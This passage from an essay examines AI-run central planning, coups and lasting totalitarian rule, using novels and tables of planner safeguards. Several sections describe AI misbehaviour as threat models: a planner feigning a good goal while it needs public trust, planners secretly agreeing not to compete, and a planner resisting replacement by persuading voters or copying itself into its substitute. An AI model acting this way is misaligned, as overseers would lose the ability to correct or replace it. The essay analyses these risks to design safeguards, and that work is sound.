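*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios of this kind all assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. This is a fair objection, because a slow change leaves time to react, and voters who can block a data centre still have some influence. But the reaction may fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that restrains AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't, so the most powerful economies could be the ones where people have the least influence. They say that nobody yet has a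 concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to make central control of business more efficient, also warn that it can centralise political power.

### Seizing power and keeping it

People could also use AI to seize a state on purpose. Coup plotters have always needed many others to cooperate, and since 2025 researchers have studied how AI might remove that need. A president could replace officers with AI systems that obey only him. An engineer could train a hidden loyalty into software that the army later buys. A company could keep its strongest model for itself and use it against a government with nothing comparable.

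A planned economy would make such a coup easier, because one system would already control food, electricity and transport, and the plotters would only have to change whom it obeyed. But if they relied on an AI to take over the country, they would have no army or civil service of their own to restrain it, and they may lose power to it if its aims differ from theirs.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that if totalitarian regimes have a redeeming feature, it is how quickly the most important of them ended. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and social or technological change among the causes that have brought down regimes.

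AI could weaken several of these causes at once. A world government would have no foreign enemies. An AI ruler, or an AI that had learned a dead ruler's aims in detail, would not age. Finnveden and colleagues divide the problem of lasting rule into preserving information, carrying out intentions and preventing disruption. Computers are already good at preserving information.

To last a very long time, a regime would need a far lower risk of falling than any regime has had. The table assumes that this risk is the same every year.

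| Chance of falling in a year | Time until the regime is as likely as not to have fallen | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |

On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork, and it long predates today's AI. He also warned that setting up a world government to prevent other catastrophes might help bring about this one. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* presents the danger as a problem for people to work on, but says it is unclear exactly what some of that work would involve.

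### Cruel control and kind control

Novelists have imagined total control by planners who hurt people and by planners who look after them. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, which first appeared in English in 1924, citizens have numbers instead of names, live in glass flats and follow a common timetable. Their ruler, the Benefactor, executes opponents in public, and surgeons remove people's imagination.

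The World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) has little need for executions because it breeds people for their jobs, trains them as infants to like those jobs, and gives them a pleasant drug when they feel low. Most people are content. One of the world's ten controllers sends the few misfits to islands where they can live with people like themselves.

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor builds robots and orders them to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. No ruler controls the robots, and they want nothing for themselves. They follow their orders by taking over all work and forbidding people to drive, play rough sports or handle sharp tools. When somebody is unhappy about this, they operate on his brain to make him happy. The inventor regrets making the robots but cannot stop them, because they protect themselves against any change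 to their orders.

*We* is the cruellest of these worlds, and many people would prefer either of the others. But someone who wants to refuse is in some ways worse off with the robots than in Huxley's World State, which at least has islands for dissenters. Total control doesn't have to involve suffering, so looking only for signs of cruelty could miss it. A planner like Williamson's robots would produce excellent figures for health, safety and reported happiness.

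### The good planner and the bad planner

A planner that brings abundance and one that dominates people could run on the same machines.

| | Good planner | Bad planner | Same or different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Stocks, costs and what people buy | The same, searched for opponents as well | Mostly the same |
| Powers | Directs investment, supplies and prices | Directs investment, supplies and prices | The same |
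| Goal | People's considered interests, within their rights | Its own power, or its ruler's | Different |
| Right to refuse | People can turn down a job or a treatment and still eat | Refusal costs people their food or home | Different |
| Right to leave | Open borders, and people keep their savings | Closed borders, or nothing to live on outside | Different |
| Correction of errors | Rewards people who report faults | Hides faults and punishes people who report them | Different |
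| Replacement | Voters can dismiss it, and a substitute is ready | Nobody can dismiss it | Different |

The planner's goal is the hardest row to check, because a planner with a bad goal would have every reason to act like one with a good goal while it still needed public trust. People can test the last four rows much more directly. For example, an inspector can turn down a job and see whether her rations still arrive, or a region can try running without the planner for a month.

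Those four rows also matter if the goal is good today. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody captures the planner's goal or it goes wrong by accident. The chance of this happening at least once in fifty years is about 39 per cent. If people can replace a bad planner within four years, good periods last a hundred years on average, and people spend about 4 per cent of the time under bad planners. If they can't replace it, the first failure is permanent. Williamson's robots have a kind goal, at least as they understand it, but they belong in the bad column in every row below the goal.

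### Would safeguards hold?

A planner could correct prices instead of giving orders, as in the version of Max that Parson prefers. He expects this to keep much of the liberty people have in a market, since a buyer who dislikes a tax on a product can pay it or buy something else. A high enough tax amounts to a ban, so the law would have to cap it. Anybody with a receipt can check a simple cap, so it is useful even against a very clever planner, but the planner might obey the cap and still defeat its purpose. For example, if it adds a 40 per cent tax at each of four stages in making an opposition newspaper, and the firms add little value of their own, the final price is about 3.8 times as high (1.4⁴). A cap on the total tax in each product would close that gap, but the planner would then look for other ways around the law.

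Courts could enforce rights against the planner. Hayek thought limits on power mattered more than whether a majority had granted it, and he wanted general rules to set those limits. Judges can tell whether the police have locked someone up or stopped her at the border, even if the planner is far more intelligent than the judges. It would be much harder for them to tell whether she lost her job because of her politics if the planner produced a million pages of reasons for cutting the job. They might need an AI to read those pages, and Kulveit and colleagues note that human review could come to depend on yet more AI. Simple, absolute rights are therefore likely to last longer than rights that require a judge to weigh reasons. But courts couldn't enforce even simple rights if the planner controlled the police who carry out their decisions.

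Several planners could compete, each running a region or an industry, with people free to move between them. This answers Hayek's point about monopoly, because people treated badly by one planner could turn to another. Competition could also restrain planners that nobody understands, since people don't have to follow a planner's reasoning to see that life is better under a different one. But planners more capable than their overseers might secretly agree not to compete, or one might defeat the rest. Competition also adds to the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a region that keeps slow human checks may lose out to one that drops them. A world government could relieve that pressure, but, as Caplan feared, it would leave people with nowhere to escape to.

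People need money to exercise the right to refuse or leave. An independent fund could pay everyone a basic income that the planner cannot stop, and people could hold some savings abroad. A planner could still undermine this by making food scarce or expensive, so the protection lasts only while people can buy from someone else.

The ability to replace the planner may be the most important safeguard and the first to weaken. If nobody remembers how to run the railways, voters can't safely dismiss the system that runs them. They would need a working substitute, trained by different people, and regular practice in switching to it. None of this is reliable against a planner that is willing to resist and more capable than everyone who might stop it. It could persuade voters that the practice was too dangerous, or copy itself into the substitute. Overseers therefore have to limit a planner's powers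 to those they can take back, and add more only after they have shown that they can take back the ones it already has.

Governments could gain new powers over AI developers for the same purpose, but Hayek's followers see a danger in this as well. Adam Thierer, in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, objects to proposals for nationalised laboratories, licences and government "kill switches". He argues that making AI "aligned" can become a pretext for political control, because somebody has to decide whose values it should be aligned with. This is a good reason to divide such powers among several bodies, but a weaker reason to reject them altogether, since the companies would then choose the values themselves.

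### Private companies with the same systems

A country that rejects central planning could still end up under something similar. In APG's hypothetical case, an AI company controls much of production. The company would have a central planner's data and many of its powers, and voters could not dismiss its managers.

In a reply to this kind of objection, reprinted by FEE (2015), Hayek granted that private economic power can be used to coerce people, but said that it never amounts to control over a person's whole life, because control of production is divided among many independent owners. This argument holds only while control stays divided, so it is a reason to break up companies as well as to oppose planners.

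The Pullman railway-carriage company came close to such control on a small scale. In the 1880s it built a town near Chicago and owned the houses, the shops and the church. When it cut wages in 1893 and 1894 without lowering rents, its workers couldn't easily find another landlord, and they went on strike. Federal troops helped to defeat the strike. But workers could move away, and in 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered the company to sell the houses. The court could do this because the state was much more powerful than the company, but a state might not be more powerful than a company whose AI supplied its food, police and legal advice.
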